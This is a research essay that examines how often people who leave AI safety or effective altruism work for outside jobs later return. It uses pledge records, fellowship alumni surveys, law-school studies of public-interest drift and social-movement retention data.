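Whitfield surveyed Giving What We Can members who had logged no donations in 2023. About 10% replied, compared with 37% of the rest of the sample. Of the 48 who replied, 20 confirmed that they had given nothing to highly effective charities, and the other 28 apparently had given something. The average unlogged amount was about $4,500. If all of the roughly 5,300 members without a logged donation had given that much, almost $25 million in donations would have been missing from Giving What We Can's records for that year, which Whitfield found implausible.

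A follow-up survey went to 50 of the people who had not replied. The six who gave a figure for their donations all reported zero. Two others said they had donated, but one was unsure how much had gone to highly effective charities, and the other's answer was not definite enough for Whitfield to count.

From these replies, Whitfield estimated that only about 5% of the members who logged nothing had given to highly effective charities in 2023. Together with the 35% who logged a donation, that makes about 40% of active members who gave that year. The evaluation later mistakenly describes this 40% as people who may not be donating, but the calculation implies that about 60% were not.

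The estimate rests on very few people. Counting the two doubtful replies as donations would raise it from about 40% to 53%. If the people who ignored the first survey had given as often as those who answered it, the figure would be about 73%. Whitfield argued for the low end because people who kept the pledge should be more willing to reply than people who would have to admit breaking it. This argument is reasonable and makes widespread unreported giving unlikely, but six answers are too few to settle the question.

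There is also an error in the opposite direction. Members can log a recurring donation, and until recently the system kept recording it until they cancelled it, even if they had stopped paying. Whitfield thought that correcting this would lower the floor of the curve. A single donation of any size is also enough for a member to count as recording, so the curve would include Alice, who gives 1%.

People can also miss a year of giving without abandoning the pledge. Most people who answered the follow-up survey said they intended to donate in future or had not had enough income in 2023. They planned to resume, much as someone on a career detour plans to return, but the survey could not establish whether they would. Whitfield suspected that people who still meant to keep the pledge were more likely to answer, and that a meaningful share of those who did not answer had abandoned it.

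### What these records miss about a return to direct work

Like Todd's test, pledge records count someone who goes into finance and never returns as retained if she keeps giving. If she moves to AI safety, takes a large pay cut and stops donating, she will look like a dropout. Donation records are generally a poor way to track the most committed people. Among highly engaged respondents to the 2024 EA Survey, 42.4% said their main approach to doing good was full-time work on an impactful cause, and only 17.4% chose effective giving.

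The surveys include questions about a person's job and career strategy, but the retention estimates use only whether the person appears again or expects to stay involved. Like the counts of named groups, these estimates don't start with people who had planned to leave for a few years and come back, so the table shows only how each figure is likely to misstate continued involvement or giving.

| Population | Measure | Period | Result | Likely direction of bias |
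|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 EA Survey respondents who gave an email address | Same address in the 2018 survey | 3 years | 15% | Far too low |
| Early EA Survey respondents | Number of 2018 respondents who had joined by the earlier survey | 4–5 years | About 60% | Too high if the survey's reach grew, too low if it shrank |
| 2022 EA Survey respondents | Traced in the 2024 survey | 2 years | 23% | Far too low |
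| 2024 EA Survey respondents | Thought it likely they would still be involved | Next 3 years | 85.9% | Too high |
| 2023–24 community survey respondents | Engagement compared with a year earlier | 1 year | 39% less, 29% more | Probably understates the decline |
| CEA conference attendees and Forum readers | Automatic match in CEA's records | About 1 year | 56–68% | Too low |
| Staff of EA organisations | Automatic match, then a check by hand | About 1 year | 70%, then about 95% | First too low, second perhaps slightly high |
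| Early pledge members | Had not left or stopped giving, at one year's rate | 5 years, extrapolated | 74% | Too high |
| Pledge members who joined in 2013–2023 | Logged any donation | 5 years | About 30% | Too low for giving, though outdated recurring entries raise it |
| Active members who pledged before 2023 | Estimated to have given to highly effective charities | 2023 only | About 40% | Uncertain, perhaps too low |

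## Has anyone measured how often people who plan to return do so?

No published study seems to have followed people who took an outside job while planning to return to AI safety, or to high-impact work in general, to see how many came back. The nearest evidence comes from 80,000 Hours, which recorded thousands of career plans and revisited some of them, and from AI safety training programmes, which report what their alumni are doing.

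### The plans that 80,000 Hours recorded

In 2014, 80,000 Hours tried to find out how much people who were "earning to give" donated. Earning to give means taking a high-paying job to give away much of the salary. The organisation's write-up, *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?*, reports that staff had identified 107 people who had plausibly made significant changes to their career plans because of 80,000 Hours, 39 of whom seemed to be earning to give. The staff picked ten of the 39 at random and asked what they had donated over the previous three years and expected to donate over the next three.

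These answers provide a baseline but no follow-up. At least two of the ten people were still students. The median person had given £1,310 in three years and expected to give £5,970 in the next three. One trader had given 77% of the group's total so far. The summary lists expected donations of £1.6 million, but the table lists about £1.1 million.

Two of the ten mentioned that they might leave. The trader thought he might quit finance, and Peter Hurford, a software developer, thought he might retire early to work for EA organisations. Hurford, who now goes by Peter Wildeford, later co-founded Rethink Priorities, so his loosely stated plan worked out. But he is easy to find because he became well known in EA. Someone who had the same idea and stayed in software would be much harder to trace, which leads to survivorship bias, the error that arises when only those who stayed or came back can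 be counted.

The actual follow-up came a year later, with ten different people. For 80,000 Hours' *how many extra donations have we caused?*, staff emailed the largest donors they knew of who had changed their plans and said they intended to earn to give. All ten replied. Three had lowered their forecasts of future donations, and one had stopped earning to give because they thought they could do more good in another way.

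A sample of ten is too small to give a useful rate, since the 95% interval for one in ten runs from under 1% to 45%. The ten were also the biggest donors, so they were probably less likely than most to lose interest. And the one person who stopped may have done what people planning a detour intend to do, if the "other way" was direct work. In 2014, 80,000 Hours said it would keep tracking people to improve its dropout estimates, but it doesn't seem to have published a later count of the 39.

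80,000 Hours did keep broader records. Staff scored each reported change of plan at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 according to how much extra impact they expected, and lowered the score if, for example, the person did not follow through. In notes to its 2018 annual review, the organisation reports 133 changes scored at 10, nine of which (about 7%) it had later downgraded. This is not a reliable estimate of how many plans fail, because two-thirds of the 133 dated from 2017 or 2018 and had had little time to go wrong, and seven of the nine downgrades came in 2018, when staff became stricter about checking. 80,000 Hours says in *Our mistakes* that it had been "overly credulous" about how easy it is to cause career changes and had not investigated such claims skeptically enough.

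80,000 Hours typically gave a score of 1, a lower category, to people who had moved to gain career capital when it was unclear how the move would work out. By the end of 2018, it had recorded 1,986 changes at that level, and staff were closely examining only a random sample of lower-scoring survey responses. According to its *End of year update on plan changes*, 55% of changes, weighted by expected impact, included finding a job that builds better career capital. The organisation had records of many plans to build career capital, but it mostly checked the people it expected to have the most impact.

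Even when a plan is recorded, it can be hard to judge whether the person carried it out. 80,000 Hours' *Studies of career change* describes 27 people, most chosen as the most impressive examples. One, Ben Clifford, had given up on teaching and planned to build career capital, then either earn to give or take a leadership role in an EA organisation. He became director of community at Giving What We Can and then a software developer. If he stayed in software and donated, he would have carried out the earning-to-give version of his plan but not the other.

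Habiba Islam's case, from the 80,000 Hours notes, shows that a long absence can end in direct work. After university she trained as a barrister, then became a consultant at PwC. For five years she kept a pledge to give away everything she earned above £25,000, but followed EA only passively. In 2018 William MacAskill and 80,000 Hours separately encouraged her to apply for a job as senior administrator of two research institutes at Oxford, and she got it. Her case can't show how often people who plan to return do so, because the notes include her for having moved and mention no earlier plan to return.

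### What AI safety programmes know about their alumni

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS) pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities", which means making AI systems more powerful.

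The 78% figure is uncertain because about 85 alumni did not reply. The share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. The capabilities category also covers different kinds of work. One alum in the statistics chose it, and two more chose it in replies that came too late to be counted. Of these three, two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of whom also worked on alignment, and the third was helping to start companies meant to improve AI safety.

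More recent figures are similar. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment post, reports that about 80% of the program's 446 alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Christopher Clay also found a share of roughly 80% in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which used 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS. He estimated that about 30 of these people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside explicit safety teams.

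Clay called his 80% figure directional because he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety. He also counted only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, whom he estimated at a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that he had found only 218 of the 446 people from MATS, and suspected that many of the others had left the field and no longer thought the fellowship worth listing. If so, the true share is lower than 80%.

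These figures show what people were doing at one time. They don't distinguish an alumnus who spent three years at a bank and came back from one who never left, or an alumnus now at a bank who plans to return from one who doesn't. Clay lists the share still in AI safety after one, two or three years as a question that someone could answer with his data.

One programme separately counted a few people who were on something like a detour. The *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* covers scholars who stayed on for a further research phase. Within five months of the programme, 61% were working full time on AI safety, 22% were pursuing a PhD and 17% had not found a job. Another 6%, at most two people in the cohort of 36, were building skills in an industry job outside AI safety. Nobody seems to have reported whether they came back.

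### Why counting arrivals doesn't help

Programmes for mid-career professionals, such as Successif, which advises people on moving into AI safety, work with people who already have careers elsewhere. But their clients are a poor sample for estimating how often people return, because they are already trying to move, and anyone who gave up on returning has no reason to apply.

Suppose 30 consultants take AI safety jobs in a given year, and all 30 had planned to move by then. If 60 consultants had made that plan, half of them followed through. If 600 had, only 5% did. Nobody knows how many people had made such plans, so the return rate can't be calculated from the number of arrivals.

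Some arrivals never planned to return. One person in 80,000 Hours' case studies was working at an investment bank in Mexico City, mainly because he wanted to be rich when he was older. After coaching from 80,000 Hours and conversations with staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, he left to work at the centre. He would count as an arrival from finance, but not as a return. In a growing field, people like him could raise the number of arrivals every year even if most people who planned to return didn't.

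### What a stated intention is worth

Without a direct measurement, one could start from research on how often people do what they intend to do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) estimates that they do so about half the time. An earlier meta-analysis by the same psychologists, *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

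The rate of about half found in this research is only weak evidence about careers. Much of the research covers behaviours such as exercise, diet and medical screening, usually over weeks or months, and people can mostly do these without anyone's permission. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less effect when people had little control over the behaviour. Someone returning to AI safety needs an employer to hire them, which suggests a rate below half. On the other hand, people probably think harder about a career than about going to the gym, and someone who fails to return at first can try again later. Half is a reasonable first guess without other information, but data on a few dozen real cases should be enough to replace it.

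People may also be poor judges of how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older reported. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

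One problem with applying this to a plan to return is that the comparison depends on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The psychologists compared their personality results with a study that had followed the same adults for about ten years, and concluded that people were underestimating future change. But they had no such check for values, which matter more here.

The second problem is that people can predict too little change without making a mistake. Suppose a 25-year-old thinks she is as likely to become more altruistic as less. Her best single guess is that at 35 she will be about as altruistic as she is now. By then she will almost certainly have moved in one direction or the other, so she will seem to have underestimated how much she would change. The study also measured how much people changed, not whether they became less altruistic. It is a reason to be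 less confident in a ten-year plan, but not a reason to think that drift usually leads away from helping others.

### Does outside work cause people to leave?

Even a reliable return rate would not measure the effect of the outside job. In the 2024 EA Survey, 17.8% of less engaged respondents said their career was not currently focused on impact, compared with 3.7% of highly engaged ones. The survey's other percentages imply that about 55% of respondents were highly engaged. Less engaged people would then be about 45% of the sample but about 80% of those who said their career was not focused on impact.

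Ordinary jobs may well wear down people's commitment, if long hours leave no time for meetups and colleagues never mention AI safety. But people who were already losing interest would also be more likely to take such jobs, or to stop looking for anything else. Alice's story fits the second explanation better, since her involvement had lapsed before she went into consulting.

A third possibility is that the survey's measure of engagement partly measures where people work. Its description of the highest level gives working at an EA-aligned organisation as an example, and also mentions using EA principles in career decisions. Someone who leaves a charity for a bank could therefore drop a level without changing her views. Todd's count of the 2014 retreat staff has the same circularity.

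This overlap must explain some of the gap, since it is built into the scale. We don't know how much of the rest comes from the job, because the survey asked about jobs and engagement at the same time. Surveying the same people every year would help show which changed first. If the job lowers engagement, engagement should fall after people start it, but if low engagement leads people to take the job, the fall should begin earlier. A new baby or an illness could produce either pattern, so a researcher would need to ask about those too.

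The survey question also doesn't identify people on a planned detour. A consultant who intends to move into AI policy in three years might reasonably say that her career is focused on impact, in which case she would not be in the 17.8% even though she has an outside job. The same could be true of a trader who is earning to give, which was the main career strategy of 21.4% of less engaged respondents and 9.8% of highly engaged ones.

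If working at a bank would weaken someone's commitment, taking a charity job instead would protect it. But if people who end up at banks were less committed to begin with, the charity job would protect it much less than a comparison of dropout rates suggests.

### A study that would settle the rate

A researcher would need to enrol people before or soon after they start the outside job, and include everyone who says then that they intend to move into AI safety later. Waiting even a few years would spoil the sample, because people who have settled into another career may forget how seriously they once meant to leave it.

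At the start of the study, each person would write down what work they plan to return to, by what date, and how likely they think it is. The researcher would also record each person's savings, salary, family situation and ties to people in the field, and get permission to look up their employment later. It would help to define "return" in advance. Otherwise a participant who ends up doing security work at an AI company could count as a success or a failure depending on who judges.

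The researcher would then check on everyone once a year until at least two years after the last planned return date. For an eight-year plan like the one in Savoie's example, that means ten years. The analysis should estimate the chance of having returned by each year, using everyone followed for that long, so that people whose planned date hasn't arrived aren't counted as failures. The researcher should ask those who don't return whether they applied for jobs and were rejected, changed their minds about the problem, or stopped trying.

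About 385 people would be enough to estimate a return rate near 50% to within five percentage points, and about 100 would be enough to estimate it to within ten. Losing touch with participants would harm the estimate more than a small sample would. If 500 people enrolled, 100 could not later be traced and 200 of the other 400 had returned, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Public employment records would help, because people who have given up on a plan may not want to answer emails about it.

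Measuring the effect of an outside job requires a comparison group. Researchers can't realistically assign people to consulting at random, but AI safety fellowships reject many applicants who score only slightly below those they accept. The two groups should be similar in skill and motivation, and more of the rejected applicants will probably take jobs outside AI safety. A researcher could follow both groups for five years and compare how many people were working on AI safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 35%, the study would need about 170 people in each group, or about 210 if researchers lost touch with a fifth of them. Most fellowships are too small for this, so several would have to pool their applicants. The comparison also couldn't separate the effect of the outside job from the effect of missing a fellowship, including its mentors and contacts.

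An easier version could start from old records. In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni about their career plans and how they weighed immediate impact against building experience. One respondent wanted to work on AI policy in the US government and was "focused mainly on building experience". Another had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt that it was worthwhile. 80,000 Hours has a much larger set of plans, many of them about ten years old. Its staff could find everyone from that period who said they were building career capital first, look up what each person does now, and publish how many returned. The people who reported their plans to 80,000 Hours were probably keener than most, so the result would be more useful as an upper estimate than as a typical rate.

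## How often do comparable plans fail in law, business and social movements?

The closest parallel is in law schools. Many students arrive hoping to practise public-interest law (roughly, representing people and causes the legal system has neglected) but then join commercial firms. Researchers have studied this "public interest drift" since the 1970s. One small study recorded what students wanted before law school, which job they took first and where they worked nine years later.

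### Law students who meant to do public-interest work

*Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996) followed students who entered the University of Wisconsin Law School in 1973. Before classes began, they described the job they hoped to have five years after graduating. Of the 128 whose early preferences and first jobs are known, 68 mentioned at least some reform or activist work, often alongside ordinary legal work. Only 14 of the 68 (21%) took a first job in legal aid, as a public defender or at a nonprofit, which were the jobs the study counted.

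The other 54 had been interested in public-interest work but started elsewhere. By 1985, only two people in the whole sample had moved into one of these jobs from another kind of work. That is about 2 in 54, or 4%, with a 95% interval from under 1% to 13%. Both had mentioned almost nothing but reform work in 1973. Among the most committed, those who had barely mentioned traditional work, the rate was about 2 in 23.

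This resembles a return rate, but the 54 had not necessarily planned to come back. A student who listed poverty law as one possibility among several did not break a plan by choosing something else. The study also compared only two jobs, so it would miss anyone who spent a few years in legal aid and left before 1985. It did not count lawyers who served poor clients from private practice, and Erlanger and colleagues warned that people outside the jobs it counted had not necessarily abandoned such clients.

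Starting in public-interest work didn't keep most people there either, since 14 of the 17 who did so had left by 1985. But those 14 had at least done some of the work, whereas most of the people who postponed it apparently never did any.

Studies at other law schools mostly measured changes in what students wanted. Erlanger and colleagues report that Robert Stover found the share of University of Denver students hoping to work in public-interest law fell from a third to a sixth during law school. At Harvard in 1986, Robert Granfield found that as many as 70% of first-year students wanted to practise public-interest law, while few third-year students expected to start outside a large firm. By Erlanger and colleagues' account, 2% of the interested students preferred legal aid, which is only one kind of public-interest job. If so, the fall from 70% to 2% that later writers sometimes attribute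 to Granfield compares two different measures.

### Why they changed course

Stover and Granfield attribute much of the change to law school itself, where students' values and self-image shifted and corporate work came to seem compatible with their goals. However, *Socialization Effects of Professional School* (Erlanger and Klegon, 1978) found that Wisconsin students' attitudes changed much less than critics of legal education had suggested. Some sceptics doubt that students were very committed to helping people to begin with, because applicants have an obvious reason to say they are.

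Bliss (2018), in *From Idealists to Hired Guns?*, tested these explanations by repeatedly interviewing 66 students at one elite law school as they made their decisions, for 153 interviews in total. In their first year, 37 of the students said they intended to do public-interest work. By their second year, 18 of those 37 had accepted internships at large firms. Bliss chose a school where drift was likely to be pronounced, so this rate of about half is not an estimate for law students in general.

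Most of the 18 had sincerely cared about social justice but hadn't known which job they wanted, and they often hid their doubts from friends who treated corporate law as a betrayal. They then had to decide early, because large firms recruited at the end of the first summer, while public-interest employers generally waited until the third year or later and often expected new lawyers to win their own fellowship funding. Applying to firms felt like a cautious way to keep an option open.

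The interviews with firms changed how the students described themselves. One student claimed an interest in litigation because he thought firms would want to hear it, and told Bliss, "because I was saying it so much I started to believe it." But many still called themselves sellouts, and nearly all said the job would be temporary and that they hoped to return to public-interest work after a few years of paying off debt.

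Three students who had chosen firms returned to public-interest work after the firms postponed or withdrew their offers during the recession. Their interest had evidently survived, but they might well not have returned if the offers had held. In most earlier research, debt did not clearly predict who drifted, although an experiment at New York University found that the form of financial aid affected students' choices.

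Some public-interest lawyers doubted that a firm was a good place to prepare. At careers events Bliss attended, one told students that people very rarely came back from firms, and another warned that a firm internship could make them look uncommitted. These speakers were recruiting, so they had a reason to exaggerate, but they were also describing how they or their colleagues might judge an application. A detour can build skills and still make a person less attractive to the employer they hope to join.

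### The "Bermuda triangle of talent"

The Dutch journalist Simon van Teutem makes a broader version of this argument in his book *The Bermuda Triangle of Talent*. After turning down offers from McKinsey and Morgan Stanley, he spent three years interviewing 212 bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. According to Roytburg (2025), he concluded that most people believe they can leave after two or three years to follow their dreams, but very few do.

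Van Teutem thinks status and the feeling of keeping every option open initially attract graduates more than money does. Money matters more once they are inside the firm. His main example is a lawyer he calls Hunter McCoy, who wanted to work in politics or at a think tank and joined a prestigious firm for two or three years to pay off his student loans. McCoy had a sum in mind that would free him to leave, but it rose with each bonus and promotion. He bought and renovated a home. In his mid-forties he was still at the firm, telling himself that a few more years would at least let him buy his children a house, to make up for rarely seeing them.

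Roytburg also reports that half of Harvard's 2024 graduates with jobs went into finance, consulting or large technology companies, compared with one in twenty who went into fields like finance or consulting in the 1970s. These figures don't measure how many people later leave. The interviews explain how someone can get stuck, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens, because Van Teutem sought out people working in these professions, from interns to partners. Anyone who had left for a charity after two years would be easier to miss.

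80,000 Hours disagrees with the fully negative view. In *Which jobs best advance your career?*, it says it has worked with many people who felt they learned a lot in these jobs and later switched to something more meaningful. It gives no numbers, and its sample is biased in the opposite direction, since people who ask for help changing careers are unusually likely to change them. It also concedes that faster routes to high-impact work often exist, so the disagreement is mainly about whether people can leave these jobs later.

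For corporate law, the American Bar Foundation's *After the JD III* (2014) reports the later jobs of 304 lawyers who had been working at firms of more than 250 lawyers two or three years into their careers. The survey covered lawyers who had entered the US profession around 2000.

| Where they worked about ten years later | Share |
|---|---|
| Still at a firm of more than 250 lawyers | 31% |
| At a smaller firm or in solo practice | 17% |
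| In-house lawyer at a business | 25% |
| Business job outside legal practice | 6% |
| Government | 11% |
| Nonprofit or education | 7% |
| Legal aid, public defence or a public-interest organisation | 1% |
| Other | 1% |

Most people leave the largest firms, but almost four-fifths of the group were still in private practice or business. Van Teutem may be right that people seldom leave for the work they had once imagined, but if he means that they can't leave, he is wrong, at least in law.

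Bliss cites a figure of 7.2% from the same data as evidence that a significant number return to public-interest work. This appears to be a misreading of the published table, whose column headings are misaligned with the numbers. The 7.2% is for nonprofits and education, a category that includes law professors. Legal aid, public defence and public-interest organisations together account for 1.1%, or about three people.

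The survey table does not separate lawyers who had planned to leave for public-interest work from those who never wanted to. About 25 of the 304 were in the nonprofit, education, legal aid and public-interest categories. If a fifth of the group had originally planned on such work, at most about 40% of them followed through. If half had planned on it, at most 17% did. Including government jobs would raise both limits considerably.

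Of 51 lawyers who began in legal aid or public defence, 57% were about ten years later working in those fields, for public-interest organisations, or in nonprofits and education, compared with 8% of those who began at the largest firms. Some of this gap must reflect differences between the people who chose each job.

### Freedom Summer

Studies of social movements follow people for longer, though they track activism rather than careers. Freedom Summer was a 1964 civil rights project in Mississippi whose volunteers, mostly college students, faced violence in which several people were murdered. The sociologist Doug McAdam later traced the volunteers and a group of accepted applicants who had withdrawn before the project began. About 20 years afterwards, 48% of the volunteers and 33% of those who had withdrawn were active in some social movement, according to figures West takes from McAdam's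 study.

The applicants who withdrew are a useful comparison group because they had wanted to join the same dangerous project at the same time. A comparison with ordinary students would mostly show that the volunteers were more politically active to begin with. The withdrawn applicants give a better idea of what the volunteers might have done if they had stayed at home, and suggest that many would have remained activists anyway.

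The comparison falls short of an experiment because nobody assigned the applicants to withdraw. Some may have had second thoughts about the cause, while others may have been frightened or forbidden to go by their parents. Any of these could also have made them less active later. The gap of 15 percentage points therefore combines the effect of taking part with existing differences, and the figures alone aren't enough to separate the two.

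Of those who withdrew, 74% were active in civil rights at some point in the five years after that summer, compared with 90% of the volunteers. This is mildly encouraging for someone who misses a first chance to do direct work. But returning to AI safety usually means changing jobs, whereas a person can join a march or a local campaign while keeping an ordinary job.

### West's comparison with churches and vegetarians

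In 2021, West used these figures, along with figures for church youth groups and vegetarians, to ask whether EA was unusually bad at keeping its members. He compared them with Todd's estimates that 10% to 40% of EA members leave over five years, depending on how engaged they are. He spent one day on the exercise and was not very happy with any of the comparisons.

To put the groups on the same scale, West again assumed a constant annual dropout rate. If a share *s* remains after *T* years, the five-year dropout rate is then

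1 − *s*<sup>5/*T*</sup>

For the Freedom Summer volunteers, this gives 1 − 0.48<sup>5/20</sup>, or about 17%, though West's table has 15%. For the applicants who withdrew, it gives 24%.

The result depends heavily on which activity one counts. West also calculated a rate from the 90% of volunteers who were active in civil rights soon after the project. He treated this as the share retained each year, which implies that 41% drop out over five years, but it includes anyone active at some point in a five-year period, so it is not an annual rate. A third calculation, based on the 11% of volunteers who were very involved in the antinuclear movement 20 years later, gave a dropout rate of 42%. Most volunteers missing from that movement had presumably never joined it.

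The method also cannot identify people who left and returned. A volunteer who gave up activism in 1968 and resumed it in 1983 would count as having stayed throughout. This matters little for a rough comparison of movements, but it hides the people who would be most informative about return.

For churches, West used a survey of former participants in the youth ministries of large Southern Baptist churches. Of those classed at the highest level, "engaged disciples", 42% no longer described themselves as highly involved. Because they had left the youth groups at different times, he calculated the annual rate that would produce a 42% loss across respondents aged 18 to 27, and got 14.5%, or 54% over five years.

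AGB objected in the comments that this counted people who had only become less involved, while Todd was estimating how many had left. Only 8% of the engaged disciples had fallen below moderate involvement, which roughly meant attending church at least once a month. With 8%, the same calculation gives a five-year rate of about 10%, the same as Todd's estimate for the most engaged EA members. West replied that the researchers had recruited respondents through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, so people who had left were likely to be missing. The 10% is therefore probably much too low, and the 54% doesn't measure how many people left.

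The vegetarian comparison originally contained a simpler mistake, because West presented annual dropout rates as five-year rates. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated that the average vegetarian remains one for 3.9 to 7.2 years. With a constant annual dropout rate *p*, the average duration is 1/*p*, so *p* is between 14% and 26%. A commenter noticed that these could not be five-year rates, since more than half of vegetarians would then last ten years. The correct five-year range is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup>, or 53% to 77%.

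West corrected the text, but his table still lists 14–26%. The paragraph above the table still describes EA's retention as similar to or slightly worse than vegetarianism's, although the post's opening summary describes it as slightly better. On the corrected figures, vegetarians drop out faster than even the least engaged group in Todd's estimates.

| Group and measure | Five-year loss at a constant rate |
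|---|---|
| Church youth, no longer highly involved | 54% |
| Church youth, no longer even moderately involved | About 10% |
| Vegetarians, no longer vegetarian | 53–77% |
| Freedom Summer volunteers, not active in any movement | 17% |
| Applicants who withdrew, not active in any movement | 24% |

Even the corrected vegetarian range is doubtful, because it assumes a constant quitting rate, which fits vegetarians badly. Another commenter pointed out that the average combines current vegetarians, who were expected to last 32 to 49 years, with former ones, most of whom had given up much sooner. If many people quit within months and the rest continue for decades, the five-year loss could be well outside West's range. His tentative conclusion that EA is slightly better than average at keeping highly engaged members may be true, but the church and Freedom Summer figures can be used to argue for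 or against it.

### Which comparisons apply to AI safety

The movement figures are more relevant to dropout from the EA community than to non-return, because a consultant could remain vegetarian, attend church and campaign against nuclear weapons without ever leaving consulting. West does mention signs that churchgoers who drift away in their teens re-engage in their late twenties or thirties. But AI safety employers are selective about whom they take, whereas churches generally accept anyone.

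Public-interest law is a much better match. Like AI safety, it has a limited number of specialised jobs, and better-paid employers compete for the same graduates, many of whom describe the better-paid job as temporary. The survey of large-firm lawyers shows that a firm can have high turnover even when very few people move into the work they once planned to do, so turnover in consulting or finance may be a poor measure of how many people return.

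Law is a weaker comparison when it comes to skills. Three years of machine learning engineering could make someone a considerably stronger candidate for technical safety research, whereas drafting corporate contracts for that long may do little for a future public defender. AI safety has also been growing, so people who return may find more openings than when they left. Both differences suggest that people who take well-chosen jobs outside AI safety should return more often than their counterparts in law.

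How much a person has already done probably matters too. Erlanger and colleagues found that, among the interested Wisconsin students whose political history was known, 14 of the 40 who had taken part in a demonstration during college went into public-interest jobs, compared with none of the 23 who hadn't. Demonstrating was a sign of commitment particular to that generation, but past action could well be informative in AI safety too. Someone who has completed a research project and knows which job they want is probably more likely to follow through than a student who hopes to help eventually. General research on intentions suggests that people carry out about half of them, but that rate looks too optimistic for plans as vague as most of the law students' were.

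## How do social circles, family life and scarce openings keep people from returning?

In 2021 West summarised calls with about 20 people who knew the EA community well, mostly organisers of local groups outside universities. The most common explanation for why members leave, which 11 of them gave without prompting, was that members can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, disagreement about causes or conflict with other members, seven mentioned a major life event, and five mentioned burnout or mental health.

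West asked about leaving the community, but the seven people who mentioned life events described something close to non-return. They said members took what was meant to be a short break and never rejoined.

Almost all of this evidence is second-hand. West asked colleagues at CEA, and then some of his interviewees, to name the people who knew most about retention, so he mainly heard from people who had stayed. An organiser may know that a member had a baby and stopped coming to meetups, but not that the member had already been bored for a year. Several interviewees also warned that people rarely leave for one reason. One thought conflict with other members was at least part of the cause almost every time a heavily engaged person left.

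The 2019 EA Survey asked far more people a similar question. About 420 respondents described someone they knew who had disengaged and who might have been a good fit for the community, and chose from a list of possible reasons.

| Reason for leaving | West's interviewees (about 20) | 2019 survey respondents (about 420) |
|---|---|---|
| No way to contribute, or no concrete opportunities | 11 | 28% |
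| Poor fit, disagreement or conflict; bad experiences with other members | 9 | 30% |
| Life event or change in circumstances | 7 | 21% |
| Burnout or mental health | 5 | No comparable figure |
| Lack of interest or motivation | Not a category | 31% |
| No friends or community interested in EA | Not a category | 25% |

The two sources mostly agree, except that lack of interest ranks first in the survey and isn't among West's categories. One likely reason is that West asked about people who had been heavily involved. When survey respondents described someone from the most engaged group, they chose lack of interest much less often, and changed circumstances and bad experiences more often. They were also more likely to say they didn't know why the person had left.

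People give different reasons when describing themselves. About 18% of respondents said their own interest in EA had fallen over the past year. The most common reason was being too busy (18% of those who gave a reason), followed by a mismatch with the community's priorities (12%) and feeling they had little more to gain from it (10%). "Too busy" is a polite answer that doesn't explain why other things came first. The survey also covers only people who were still interested enough to fill it in.

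Marisa Jurczyk asked her 18 interviewees to refer her to people who had withdrawn from or left EA, but only two of the people they suggested agreed to talk, and both were still substantially involved. Three of the 18 felt they had drifted from EA values. One blamed conflict with several members, another burnout, and the third burnout combined with a move away from a city with an active community. All three were earning to give, but none thought their career had caused the change, and three people are far too few to show that it did.

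### How losing touch can end a plan

Social contact could affect a plan to return in several ways, each making the next more likely. Suppose a graduate who wants to work on AI policy joins a consulting firm in a city with no EA group and plans to stay for three years.

She first loses casual contact with people who work on AI safety. Her new colleagues then ask when she expects to become a manager, whereas her old friends would have asked when she was going to apply for policy jobs. She also hears less about which organisations are growing, what skills they want and who is about to leave a job. Meanwhile she gets good at consulting, and people start to treat her as a consultant. When she eventually goes to an AI safety event, she knows few people and can't follow the arguments. She may conclude that the field is for other people, even though she is as worried about AI as ever.

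The evidence is strongest for the importance of contact. Twelve of West's interviewees named friends and community as a reason people stay, making it the most common reason. In the 2019 survey, respondents chose up to three factors that mattered most for keeping them in EA, and 43% chose personal contacts while 27% chose a local group. Fifteen of Jurczyk's 18 interviewees thought losing their connection to the community in some way would cause them to stop being an EA. For two who worked at EA-aligned organisations, losing the job might be enough.

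Michelle Hutchinson, who was on CEA's 2011 team, wrote in the discussion of Savoie's data that making a few very altruistic friends with good ideas about what to do had made a huge difference to her. In the same discussion, Todd expected social ties and identity to be better predictors of who stays than how dedicated people claim to be. He thought that someone who works at an EA organisation would be more likely to stay than someone who intends to donate half their income but has no good friends in the community.

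These answers don't show that losing contact causes people to leave. As with outside jobs, the cause may run the other way, since someone who is losing interest will probably skip meetups and stop replying to messages. People who have stayed are also guessing at what would make them leave. Friends mainly give people a reason to stay in the community, so the news they pass on may matter more than their company in whether someone who has left returns.

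Some of West's interviewees wanted to reduce what they called "trust culture", in which EA organisations prefer to hire people they know or who have been vetted by someone they trust. A consultant who has been away for three years may still hear about a public vacancy, but the hiring manager is less likely to know her or anyone who can vouch for her recent work. She could be at a disadvantage even if her skills have improved.

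### Can a workplace change what people act on?

Whether a new job changes a person's identity is harder to test, because people choose their jobs. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, avoided this problem by changing only what bankers were thinking about. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and randomly asked them either about their work or about everyday matters such as watching television. Each banker then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which outcomes could earn money.

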